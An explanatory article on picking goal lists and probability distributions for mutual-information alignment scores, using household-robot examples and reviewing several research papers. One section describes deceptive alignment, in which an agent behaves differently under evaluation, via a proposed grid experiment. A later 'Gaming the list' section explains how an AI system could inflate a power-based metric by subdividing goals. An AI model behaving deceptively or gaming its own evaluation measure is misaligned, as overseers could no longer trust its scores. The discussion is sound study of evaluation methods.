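# Choosing a probability distribution over an AI system's intended goals

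## What a goal-tracking score measures and why it needs probabilities for goals

An AI system is aligned, in the common meaning of the word, when it does what the people it serves want. One way to check this is to give it a task and look at the result. A goal-tracking score instead measures how much the result depends on what people want, across the whole range of things they might want. For example, a thermostat with a broken dial that always keeps a room at 20 degrees would pass a test on any day its owner wants 20 degrees. But its goal-tracking score would be zero, because the temperature doesn't depend on what she wants.

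Before computing a goal-tracking score, the evaluator has to decide which goals people might have and how probable each one is. Both requirements come from the mathematics behind the score, which was developed for communication engineering. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) described a message as one selected from a set of possible messages. The message's meaning was irrelevant to the engineer, who had to build a telegraph that worked for every message in the set because nobody knew which one the sender would choose. The designer of an AI system is in much the same position with respect to its users' goals, which helps explain why alignment researchers borrowed the mathematics. But the mathematics doesn't account for what the goals mean, and this causes problems discussed later.

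### Four household jobs and two faulty robots

Suppose the owner of a home robot may ask it to tidy the kitchen, tidy the lounge, lock the front door or lock the back door. These four jobs are the goal family, the goals that the evaluator counts as possible. The intended goal, G, is a random variable, which means that each possible goal has a probability. These probabilities form the goal distribution, which statisticians call a prior. For now, each job has probability 1/4.

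The entropy of G is the average uncertainty about the goal, in bits:

$$H(G) = -\sum_g p(g)\,\log_2 p(g)$$

With four equally likely goals, this comes to 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions needed to identify the goal. The first settles whether it is a room or a door, and the second settles which of the two. Eight equally likely goals would give 3 bits, and a single certain goal would give 0.

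Now take two robots, each with a fault.

| Intended goal | Robot A leaves | Robot B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | kitchen tidy | kitchen tidy |
| Tidy the lounge | lounge tidy | kitchen tidy |
| Lock the front door | front door locked | front door locked |
| Lock the back door | front door locked | back door locked |

This is a response table, which gives, for each goal, the probabilities of the states the house could end up in. Information theorists call it a channel. Neither robot behaves randomly, so each entry here is a single state with probability 1.

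Imagine an observer who knows the table but did not hear the request. She comes home and looks at the house. The goal-tracking score, I(G;S), is the mutual information between the goal G and the state S, meaning the uncertainty she started with minus the uncertainty she has left on average:

$$I(G;S) = H(G) - H(G \mid S)$$

Half the time Robot A leaves a tidy room, and she knows which job the owner wanted. The other half of the time she finds the front door locked and can't tell whether the owner asked for the front or the back, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits remain, so Robot A scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Robot B confuses the rooms instead of the doors and also scores 1.5. Both robots lose half a bit to aliasing, where different goals lead to the same behaviour. Dividing the score by H(G) gives a normalised score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.75 for both. Their attainment,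 the probability that the robot achieves its owner's goal, is also 0.75, since each does three jobs out of four.

Few owners would regard these robots as interchangeable. A back door left open all night matters more than an untidy lounge, and an owner who never asks for the lounge would not notice Robot B's fault at all. Mutual information has no place for the first consideration, how much a goal matters. It does have a place for the second, how often the goal comes up, as the longer form of the definition makes visible:

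$$I(G;S) = \sum_g p(g) \sum_s p(s \mid g)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid g)}{p(s)}, \qquad p(s) = \sum_g p(g)\,p(s \mid g)$$

The response table gives p(s|g), and an engineer can fill it in by issuing each request many times and recording what happens. Experiments on the robot can't determine p(g). The formula uses p(g) twice, to weight each goal and to compute p(s). The robots tie at 1.5 bits because the goals have equal probabilities. Even with both robots unchanged, Robot A scores worse relative to Robot B as the evaluator puts more probability on the doors.

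### An experiment in which the goal never varies

It is surprisingly easy to write down a score of this kind and forget the distribution. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, uses mutual information to separate two ways in which an AI system can go wrong. In goal drift, the system openly pursues a goal that differs from the one humans intended. In deceptive alignment, it pursues a different goal but hides this while under evaluation. Young's variables are the human's intended goal H, the agent's actual goal A, the agent's behaviour B and the observation context O, which is 1 during evaluation and 0 otherwise. (The notation is unlucky. H by itself is what the previous pages called G, while H( ) still means entropy, so H(H) is the entropy of the human's goal. And A has nothing to do with Robot A.)

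An ideally aligned system, for Young, meets these conditions:

- I(H;A) ≈ H(H): someone who knew the agent's goal would thereby know the human's.
- I(A;B) ≈ H(A): the agent's behaviour gives away its goal.
- I(B;O|A) ≈ 0: for an agent with a given goal, observation makes no difference to behaviour.

Goal drift means that I(H;A) falls far below H(H). Deceptive alignment means that the agent's behaviour carries much less information about its goal during evaluation than at other times (I(A;B|O=1) ≪ I(A;B|O=0)).

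Young then proposes a small experiment, the "Cunning Collector", to test these quantities. An agent learns from rewards as it moves around a grid collecting items. The humans want it to collect Type G items. The grid also has secret Type S items, which have zero or negative value during evaluation but high value in deployment, and the environment may include a cue that indicates which of the two the agent is in. Young expects a capable agent to learn to collect Type G items during evaluation and Type S items otherwise. The experimenter would infer the agent's goal, A′, from what it has learned (in a simple agent, from the values it assigns to moves towards Type S items), count how often each combination of H, A′, B and O occurs over many episodes, and compute the mutual information from the counts. Young predicts that I(H;A′) would be low, whereas an aligned agent would have I(H;A) ≈ H(H).

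The human's goal is the same in every episode, so H takes the value "collect Type G" with probability 1 and H(H) = 0. The Informational Turn's *MTC overview* (2012), an introduction to Shannon's theory, illustrates this with playing cards: a random draw from an ordinary deck yields 5.7 bits, and a draw from a deck of 52 kings of spades yields none. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so I(H;A) is also 0 for every agent on the grid. The faithful collector of Type G items, the deceiver, and an agent that only walks into walls all score 0. They all satisfy Young's condition for alignment, because 0 = 0, and none can satisfy the condition for goal drift, because mutual information cannot be negative.

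The comparison between evaluation and deployment has a similar problem. Young predicts a low I(A′;B|O=1) and a high I(A′;B|O=0). But if the experimenter trains one agent and infers one goal for it, A′ does not vary either, so both quantities are 0. They are informative only across agents with different goals. The paper describes this experiment but reports no results, and running it once would have revealed the zeros.

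The experimenter can fix this by making H vary, with the humans wanting Type G items in some episodes and a third type in others, and signaling which they want. If each goal has probability 1/2, then H(H) is 1 bit, an agent whose own goal follows the signal scores 1, and an agent that cares only about Type S items scores 0, which is the contrast Young wanted. If the humans want the third type in only one episode out of a hundred, H(H) and the gap between the two agents' scores both drop to about 0.08 bits. Someone therefore has to choose the probabilities, because the rules of the grid don't determine them.

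Young's opening illustration has the same gap. An AI gardener named Alpha works for an owner who likes natural-looking beds of native plants, and Alpha, sincerely trying to please, plants imported tulips in hexagons. Young describes this as low mutual information between the owner's goal and Alpha's. But mutual information depends on how goals vary across cases, so with one owner who has one taste, it is 0 whatever Alpha plants. The description makes sense only for a population of owners who have different tastes and all get hexagons.

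Other recent work uses the same vocabulary with varying caution. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) attributes the benefit of structured prompts to higher mutual information between what the user intends and what the model produces. It presents this only as a conceptual framework, computes none of the quantities, and notes that a rigorous version would need, among other things, a well-defined space of intents. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats "what humans truly want" as a hidden variable that reaches the learner through two stages, the human's own judgement and then the feedback the human gives. It focuses on the capacity of this two-stage channel, which is the most information the channel can carry under any distribution of inputs. How much information about people's wants actually gets through still depends on how probable each want is.

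### Whose probabilities they are

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, are explicit about the distribution. They study one human and one robot. The human has a goal from a finite set of N candidates and acts on it. The robot cannot see the goal, but its own actions help determine what the human's actions achieve. Starting from a state s, the two of them produce a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states over a limited number of steps. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and that trajectory:

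$$\mathrm{Rev}(s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s)$$

This is the goal-tracking score with the whole history of states in place of the final state. It has a practical advantage over Young's I(H;A) because the evaluator does not have to find a goal inside the agent. Young concedes that having to find one is a serious obstacle in large language models.

The probabilities come in through an assumption the paper labels A1. The goal distribution belongs to whoever would infer the goal from the trajectory. It represents either that person's uncertainty about which goal this particular human has or, where records of a population of interactions exist, how often each goal occurs in that population. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the distribution uniform unless they state otherwise, so each of the N goals has probability 1/N.

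The owner of the home robot knows which door she wants locked, so for her the entropy of G is 0 and she can learn nothing about her own goal from the state of the house. G is random only to someone who doesn't know her goal. An engineer at the factory who knows nothing about the household might give each job a probability of 1/4, while a technician with a year of request logs would use the frequencies in the logs. They will compute different scores for the same robot, and both can be right, because each score describes what that person would learn by looking at the house. This is rather awkward for a measure of alignment, because people who quote an alignment score usually mean it as a fact about the machine, and this one depends partly on the observer.

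Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also require that the distribution be set before the interaction starts and that it not depend on the robot's policy. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a good reason for this kind of rule in an argument about misalignment generally. Nobody can observe intentions directly, and "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader aim or an outcome the user would have endorsed. An evaluator who decides what people intended only after seeing what happened can describe almost any bad outcome as unintended. The same freedom would let an evaluator choose goal probabilities that give a better score to a system whose faults are already known. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026), a working paper on coordination between agents, makes the related demand that any empirical study declare its objective and the distribution from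 which it samples states.

If behaviour ignores the goal, goal revelation is 0 under every distribution. A robot that tidies the kitchen whatever its owner says scores 0, even though it does the right job a quarter of the time when all the goals are equally likely. The score applies to the whole set of responses, one for each goal, so a single evening on which the robot locked the front door has no score. The evaluator also needs to know what the robot would have done if the owner had wanted something else.

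### A full score for a robot that is always wrong

A third robot, Robot C, tidies the lounge when asked for the kitchen and the kitchen when asked for the lounge. It swaps the doors in the same way, so its attainment is 0. An observer who knows its response table can still infer the owner's goal with certainty from the state of the house, because a tidy lounge means that she wanted the kitchen. Robot C therefore scores the full 2 bits, a normalised score of 1, which is higher than the scores of the two robots that do three of the four jobs.

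This problem remains under any goal distribution. Each outcome still corresponds to exactly one goal, so H(G|S) is 0 and the score equals H(G). The same is true of any system that produces a different outcome for each goal, even if the outcomes are wrong.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version that allows for noise. Suppose any system's responses are reassigned among the goals, so that pursuing one goal delivers what pursuing another used to deliver. If the distribution over goals is uniform, goal revelation does not change. This holds because the overall mix of trajectories stays the same, and the average uncertainty about the trajectory given the goal is an average over the same responses in a different order. Attainment can collapse completely, because it depends on which response goes with which goal.

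Their smallest example has two goals, each with probability 1/2. In the aligned interface, the human gets the intended outcome with probability 0.9. In the swapped interface, the human gets the other goal's outcome with probability 0.9. Otherwise, both interfaces end in a failure that looks the same for either goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both, but attainment is 0.9 in the aligned interface and 0 in the swapped one. Unequal goal probabilities would not make goal revelation differ between the interfaces. In both, the observer learns the goal completely with probability 0.9 and otherwise learns nothing, so goal revelation is 0.9 × H(G) under any distribution.

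A system that always fails can score above zero even if it doesn't swap jobs consistently. Suppose a fourth robot never does the requested job and picks at random among the other three. The observer can then rule out the job that the robot did, and if the four goals are equally probable, the score is log₂(4/3), about 0.415 bits.

*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) makes the same point about interfaces. The paper aims to train devices such as prosthetic limbs to interpret a user's signals without knowing the user's goal. It notes that randomly permuting the keys of a keyboard preserves the mutual information between the user's command and the next state, since each key still produces its own character. It therefore adds a second term, the information that passes from the current state to the user's command, on the assumption that people give noisier commands through an interface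 that confuses them. Across 540,000 examples of people using keyboard and eye-gaze interfaces, the combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with actual task performance. That correlation is moderate but useful for a method with no access to the user's goals, and it depends on confused users giving noisier commands. An owner who had worked out Robot C's habits would give clear commands, asking for the lounge whenever she wanted the kitchen, and would get everything she wanted. A full score therefore shows that the owner's wishes affect what happens in the house, and that a different pairing of requests and jobs would serve her perfectly.

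Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that high attainment guarantees high goal revelation, provided that the goals are equally likely and no trajectory satisfies two of them at once. With two goals, an attainment of 0.9 requires at least 0.531 bits of goal revelation. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones, because an evaluator who measured 0.3 bits in this case could rule out an attainment of 0.9 without checking any outcome against its intended goal.

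Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated how well the score picks out the best option when the outcomes haven't been scrambled. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, and in each state a human with one of five goals chose the best of eight actions. They ranked the states by goal revelation and by the guaranteed minimum, which in this setting gives the same ranking as average attainment. The mean rank correlation within an environment (Kendall's τ) was 0.62, and the two rankings agreed on the best state in 41.8% of environments. The state with the highest minimum was usually near the top on revelation too, at the 96th percentile on average. An evaluator who cares whether people get what they want should also measure attainment, which depends on the same probabilities because it is averaged over goals. Those probabilities usually come from one of four sources: the designer's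 uncertainty before any evidence, the posterior after updating that uncertainty on evidence by Bayes' rule, the training tasks in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, or the goals of a population of users.

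## Listing the possible goals

The evaluator needs a list of goals before assigning probabilities, and the length of that list limits the goal-tracking score. The score can't exceed the entropy of the distribution, which is at most log₂ N bits for N goals and reaches that maximum when the goals are equally likely. The maximum is 3.32 bits for ten goals and 9.97 bits for a thousand. If the goals are equally likely, a score of 3 bits leaves the observer with no doubt about the goal when there are eight, but with about 7 bits of doubt when there are a thousand. A score in bits is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports N.

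The number of outcomes also limits the score. Across the four household jobs, Robots A and B each leave the house in one of three states, so neither can score more than log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. This limit holds however the evaluator splits or merges those jobs and whatever probabilities she gives them.

### Ten goals instead of four

The two robots tied at 1.5 bits on a list of four jobs. Robot A locks the front door when the owner wants the back door locked, and Robot B tidies the kitchen when she wants the lounge tidied. Suppose a second evaluator thinks "lock the back door" combines several goals, such as keeping burglars out, keeping the dog in, and stopping the door banging in the wind. He replaces that entry with seven and gives each of the resulting ten goals a probability of 1/10. For all seven, Robot A locks the front door and Robot B locks the back door, which is what the owner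 wants.

Since each goal leads to a single state, the score is the entropy of the state. Robot A now leaves the kitchen tidy with probability 0.1, the lounge tidy with probability 0.1 and the front door locked with probability 0.8. For Robot B the probabilities are 0.2 for the kitchen, 0.1 for the front door and 0.7 for the back door.

$$I_A = 0.2\log_2 10 + 0.8\log_2 1.25 \approx 0.922$$

$$I_B = 0.2\log_2 5 + 0.1\log_2 10 + 0.7\log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.7} \approx 1.157$$

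The tie is gone, although neither robot has changed. Other lists, again with equal probabilities, give other results:

| List | Score A | Score B | Attainment A | Attainment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four jobs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Back door split into seven | 0.922 | 1.157 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Lounge split into seven | 1.157 | 0.922 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Both doors merged into one goal | 1.585 | 0.918 | 1 | 0.67 |

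In the last row, the evaluator counts "lock a door" as one goal that either door satisfies, and the owner asks for each door half the time. The measurement no longer reflects Robot A's fault, so its normalised score is a perfect 1. Using attainment instead doesn't avoid the problem, because attainment changes even more than the score does.

The equal probabilities cause the trouble. Splitting the back-door goal into seven variants raised the total probability that the owner wants the back door locked from 0.25 to 0.7. If the second evaluator had instead divided the original 1/4 equally among the variants, giving each 1/28, both robots would still score 1.5 bits, but their normalised scores would fall from 0.75 to about 0.56 because H(G) would rise to 2.70 bits. The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to possibilities that nobody has reason to rank, so it can be applied only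 after someone has decided what counts as one possibility.

### Aliasing and ambiguity

On the ten-goal list, an observer who finds Robot A's front door locked still has eight goals to choose between. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split this kind of remaining uncertainty into two parts. They put two goals in the same behaviour class, Z, if the human acts identically under both in every situation that can arise. The uncertainty that remains after an observer has seen the trajectory ξ is then

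$$H(G \mid \xi) = H(G \mid Z) + H(Z \mid \xi)$$

The first term is aliasing, the uncertainty about the goal that would remain even if the observer knew exactly how the human was behaving. The second is ambiguity, which arises when different behaviours produce trajectories that the observer can't tell apart. A goal affects the trajectory only through behaviour, so the score can't exceed H(Z), the entropy of the behaviours. If a hundred goals induce only two behaviours, the score is at most 1 bit, even though the nominal ceiling, log₂ 100, is 6.64 bits. Adding goals to a list raises the nominal ceiling, but it raises the highest possible score only if people act differently on the new goals.

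The behaviour in this definition is the human's, whereas the household's response table describes the robot's. This affects how an evaluator would classify Robot A's fault. Suppose the owner presses one button for the front door and another for the back, and the robot locks the front door either way. Her behaviour differs but the result is the same, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues would call the loss ambiguity. If she instead says "lock up" whichever door she means, the loss is aliasing, and no robot could do better without more information from her. An engineer can fix the first problem by repairing the robot and the second by giving the owner another button.

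Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated both terms in their simulation of 1,000 random environments. With five equally likely goals, the observer starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty. On average, the observer learned 0.497 bits from the trajectory, while ambiguity accounted for 1.687 bits and aliasing for 0.138. Aliasing occurred in about a third of the states, those where one action was the human's best choice for two or more goals. Each pair of goals that shared an action added exactly 0.4 bits of aliasing, because the observer had to guess between them two times in five.

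These figures don't show that aliasing is usually minor. The simulation's five goals were the five possible outcomes, so the list held no near-duplicates, and the actions had random effects, which made ambiguity large. For the household list of ten goals, by contrast, if we treat the robot's actions as the behaviour, all the remaining uncertainty is aliasing, which amounts to 2.4 bits for Robot A and 2.17 bits for Robot B.

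### What an entry on the list can be

How many goals a list contains depends partly on the form that they take.

| Form | Example | Two entries are the same goal if |
|---|---|---|
| Set of states | every state in which the back door is locked | they contain the same states |
| Set of trajectories | every evening on which the back door is locked before the lights go out | they contain the same trajectories |
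| Reward function | 1 point when the robot locks the back door | the answer depends on the use |
| Program | a script that reads the house's log and returns yes or no | they return the same answer for every log |

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes that AI systems should increase people's power to attain a wide range of goals. It uses the first form, treating a goal as a statement about the world, or equivalently as the set of states in which the statement is true. This merges some duplicates. In a model of the house that records only rooms and doors, the second evaluator's seven wants are all the same set of states, which leaves him with four goals again. If the model also records where the dog is, "keep the dog in" becomes a different set, because a dog shut in the kitchen satisfies it too.

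A goal could also be a single state, but Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, reject this as too specific for complex environments. They also object to how a list of such goals changes when someone refines the model of the world. If the model starts to record whether the hall light is on, every state becomes two states and the number of single-state goals doubles. Ten such details would raise the ceiling by 10 bits, even if nobody wanted anything new. A goal defined as a set of states would simply include both versions of each state.

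Some goals concern what happens along the way as well as the final state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the examples of eating an apple after finishing the coffee and of never entering a room. They represent a goal as the set of trajectories that satisfy it, which could again be a set of states if each state recorded everything that had happened before. The observer can confirm that the first goal has been met as soon as the person eats the apple, but can confirm the second only when the period of observation ends. Their framework does not cover goals with no time limit.

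The closest thing to a program in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' work is a monitor automaton, a simple machine that reads a logged trajectory and determines whether the trajectory satisfies a goal. Standard algorithms can decide whether two finite automata always agree, but no algorithm can do this for programs in general. An evaluator who lists programs therefore can't be sure of finding all the duplicates.

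Entries can also overlap without being duplicates, so that one trajectory satisfies several goals at once. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a minimum for the score that holds for overlapping goals under a uniform distribution. It needs only the attainment, P, and the average number of listed goals that a trajectory satisfies, intended or not, K:

$$I(G;\xi) \ge P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

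K/N is the probability that a trajectory satisfies a randomly chosen goal by luck. For Robot B on the original list, P is 0.75 and K/N is 0.25, which guarantees at least 0.79 bits. On the list with seven back-door wants, P rises to 0.9, but K/N rises to 0.52 because one locked door satisfies seven of the ten goals, so the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.49 bits. A robot can therefore look more successful on a list of overlapping goals even though its success is weaker evidence that it responded to the owner.

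### Reward functions that are the same goal

Duplicates are harder to spot among reward functions. A reward function awards points for each step, depending on the current state, the action and the next state. The robot tries to collect as many points as it can, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a point by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. Awarding 2 points instead of 1 for locking the back door makes no difference to what a perfect point-collector does. Neither does potential-based shaping, which picks any number Φ(s) for each state (0 for states where the task ends) and changes the reward to

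$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let Φ be 10 in the hall and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. The robot gets 9 extra points for entering the hall and loses 10 if it leaves on the next step. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. If the robot stays longer, it loses 1 point for each extra step, and the discounted total is still zero. The new reward function appears to be mostly about the hall, yet a robot that maximises it will behave exactly like one whose reward depends only on the door.

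*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions are interchangeable for which purposes. It groups two reward functions together if some object of interest, such as the set of best policies, is the same for both. The list of possible goals will include reward functions that produce identical expert behaviour, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish between them.

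Which reward functions count as the same goal depends on what the evaluator is studying. For a perfect optimiser, R and 2R are one goal. Many models of human behaviour instead assume Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions more often but still make mistakes, and make fewer when more is at stake. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping leaves such a person's behaviour unchanged. Doubling the reward makes the person more careful, so an observer with enough data could tell R from 2R. An evaluator who cares only about which job the owner wants would still treat them as one goal, while one who cares how badly she wants it would keep them separate.

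An evaluator who merges duplicates must also decide what probabilities to give the remaining goals. For example, a list might have six reward functions: one each for the kitchen, the lounge and the front door, and three for the back door (the original, a doubled version and a shaped version). If all six are equally likely, the back door gets a probability of 1/2, and Robots A and B score 1.25 and 1.46 bits. If the evaluator merges the three back-door functions and adds up their probabilities, the scores stay the same. If she instead gives each of the four remaining goals a probability of 1/4, both scores return to 1.5 bits. Only the second procedure removes the effect of the duplicates, and it does so by discarding her original distribution.

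Reward functions usually come from a continuous range that contains infinitely many versions of each goal. A uniform distribution over that range gives each goal a probability equal to the share of the range its versions occupy, and that share is not based on what people want.

A merge that is correct in one house can also be wrong in another. Two reward functions that differ only in how they treat a jammed lock are equivalent in a house where turning the key always locks the door, but not in a house where the lock can jam. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action has different effects in a new environment, a reward function that was equivalent to another in the old environment can assign that action any expected reward in the new one. The result requires rewards that may depend on the next state, as they do here. An evaluator who merges reward functions based on tests in one environment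 should recheck the merges before using the list in another.

### Goals missing from the list

A goal that is not on the list has probability zero and contributes nothing to the score. Suppose the owner sometimes wants the gas turned off, and both robots do nothing when asked. If the evaluator leaves this goal off the list, both robots still score 1.5 bits. If she adds it and gives each of the five goals a probability of 1/5, their attainment falls from 0.75 to 0.6, as it should, but their scores rise to 1.92 bits. The scores rise because an untouched house is a fourth possible outcome for each robot, and an observer who sees it can infer that the owner wanted the gas off. The normalised score also rises, from 0.75 to 0.83.

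Robotics researchers faced the problem of missing goals earlier, in systems that infer what a person wants from her actions. These systems usually start with a list of possible objectives and update the probability of each as evidence comes in. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) pointed out that this method compares the listed objectives without checking whether any of them is correct. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea further. It describes a robot that also estimates β, a measure of how closely the person's actions fit the objective under consideration. A low β for every objective on the list suggests that the right one is missing.

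In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's possible objectives could depend on distance from the laptop but not on distance from the person's body. When the participants steered clear of the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they steered clear of their own bodies, its confidence was low for every objective, as intended. But with the person in a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the body also happened to avoid the laptop, and from such a path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about distance from the laptop.

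That last case is the worrying one for an evaluator, because nothing in the evidence shows that a goal is missing. Bobu and colleagues add that the more objectives a robot can consider, the more likely it is that a wrong one will fit. A longer list therefore leaves out fewer goals but makes each omission harder to notice. They propose using more varied evidence, since a wrong objective is unlikely to explain everything a person does.

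An evaluator who lists every possible goal can still infer the wrong one if they are mistaken about what people could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In their simulations, a robot learned from demonstrations of routes across grids containing lava, and the true reward function was always among those it considered. Most errors about the available routes did little harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of error. The mean loss was highest, at 2.059, when the best route was unavailable to the person and she had options the robot didn't know about. It was 0.228 when the best route was unavailable to her but the robot's set included all her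 options. In one example, the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava, which was the opposite of what she wanted.

More recent systems build the list as they go. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes new sets of goals after each round of conversation, revises old ones and discards those that no longer seem plausible. One version also estimates a probability for each set. Most work on inferring goals in human-robot collaboration still assumes a fixed list, according to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025).

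A growing list helps an assistant but makes evaluation harder. Each new goal lowers the total probability of the existing ones and changes the maximum possible score. A growing list also conflicts with Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' requirement that the distribution be fixed before the interaction begins. An evaluator could let a language model collect goals during a trial period, then fix the list before measuring anything.

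To guard against omitting goals, Heitzig and Potham require every possible state to satisfy at least one goal on the list. This rule is weak, since a list passes even if its only goal is one that every state satisfies. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the rule and allow trajectories that satisfy no goal.

### Gaming the list

An evaluator who wants Robot A to win can pick the list that splits the lounge or the one that merges the doors, and she could defend either in good faith. An AI system that optimises a measure based on a list of goals may have a similar opportunity. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power is an example. It raises the person's discounted probability of attaining each goal on the list to an exponent greater than 1, adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain therefore has log₂ k bits of power. Adding an unattainable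 goal changes nothing, because Heitzig and Potham made this one of their axioms, but splitting an attainable goal can increase the person's measured power. If she can attain any of the four household jobs for certain, she has 2 bits. Replacing one job with seven slightly different versions, all just as attainable, gives her 3.32 bits without enabling her to do anything new.

An AI system meant to increase people's power could therefore get credit for subdividing the goals it already serves, if it had any influence over the list. Such influence is plausible because Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals. An AI system that relied on its own learned representations would be helping to write the list used to score it. Heitzig and Potham also describe an alternative version of their measure that doesn't require choosing goals separately.

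Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this kind of objective can game the choice of its goal family. They recommend using their minimum for overlapping goals only to monitor a system and never to train it, because rewarding a system on a measurement corrupts the measurement. They also announce a companion manuscript on the gaming problem and an architectural fix for it, but the manuscript does not appear to be public yet.

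## Using the designer's uncertainty, before and after evidence

An evaluator who has settled on a list of goals could ask the system's designer how probable each one is. Designers have usually thought hard about what their users will want, and they often have customer research that outsiders haven't seen. But an evaluation involves three sets of beliefs, the designer's, the evaluator's and the system's, and the evaluator can easily put the wrong set into the formula.

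### Designer, evaluator and robot

The home robot's designer has beliefs about what owners want. The evaluator, who may work for another company, has her own, and the goal-tracking score uses hers. She can adopt the designer's probabilities if she trusts them. The robot's software may also store a probability for each goal and use these numbers to choose actions. But she is testing the robot, so its stored probabilities affect the score only through the response table.

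Robot A, which locks the front door whichever door its owner asks for, could be the product of such a belief. Suppose its microphone always gets the rooms right but mistakes one door for the other 20% of the time. Suppose also that the designer programmed the robot to assume that 90% of door requests are for the front. When the microphone registers "back door", the robot applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the evidence under that goal and rescales the results to add up to 1:

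$$P(\text{back} \mid \text{"back door"}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

The front door is still more probable, so the robot locks it. If the designer changes the programmed probabilities to 50% for each door, the robot will follow its microphone and lock the right door 80% of the time. For an evaluator who gives each of the four jobs a probability of 1/4, the score will rise from 1.5 bits to 1.64 and attainment from 0.75 to 0.9, although her own probabilities haven't changed.

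She would be wrong to copy the robot's original probabilities into her goal distribution, because the assumption that caused the fault would also make it look harmless. With 0.45 on the front door and 0.05 on the back door, Robot A's attainment would be 0.95 and its normalised score 0.86.

The robot that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study knows the list of goals but has no probabilities for them. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, also keeps the probabilities outside the system, and proposes testing a decision-making system by simulating it many times. Each run draws a set of value weights from a distribution that represents uncertainty about an institution's preferences. The evaluator then estimates the average utility, the variance and the chance of an unacceptable outcome. The evaluator doesn't need to know the system's internals, but someone still has to supply the distribution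 over weights.

A designer who is certain what users want can't supply a usable distribution over goals. She puts all the probability on one goal, so every system scores 0 bits, as in Young's experiment, and the normalised score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The evaluator could ask what probabilities she would have given before she became certain, or get them from someone else.

### Asking the designer

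Structured expert elicitation collects people's probabilities by a fixed procedure. Typically, an interviewer questions several experts separately, records their reasons, lets them revise their answers after seeing the others', and combines the results by a rule chosen in advance. Questions work best when they concern something the expert could have observed. For the home robot, the interviewer might ask on how many of 100 evenings an owner would want a door locked, and on how many of those it would be the back door. If the answers are 40 and 10, the back door has a probability of 0.1. The interviewer can check this by also asking directly on how many of the 100 evenings the owner would want the back door locked. A designer who then says 25 hasn't yet settled on a distribution.

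A designer can assign probabilities one at a time to a short list of goals. If the goals are reward functions, there are too many for that, but the designer can still describe what a plausible reward function looks like. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir match several such descriptions to probability distributions. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a distribution that peaks at zero is suitable. If the task is to reach some target, most states should have low rewards and a few should have high ones, so they use a distribution with peaks at both ends.

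Ramachandran and Amir also worked through a more specific case, adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. Two states of the dungeon that differ in a single detail, such as whether a door is locked, often have related rewards, because the door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. They expressed this with the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets whose neighbouring atoms influence each other. A designer doesn't need to know the Ising model to say whether a small change in the dungeon usually matters to the player.

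### A stated reward as evidence

The reward function a designer writes is also evidence about what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward function as an observation about the true one. The designer wrote it with certain training environments in mind, and it probably produces good behaviour there but may be wrong elsewhere.

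Their reward functions are weighted sums of features, such as the number of squares of grass that the robot crosses. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, w the weights that she really wants, and M̃ the training environment. Optimising w̃ in M̃ produces certain average features, φ̃. The posterior is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

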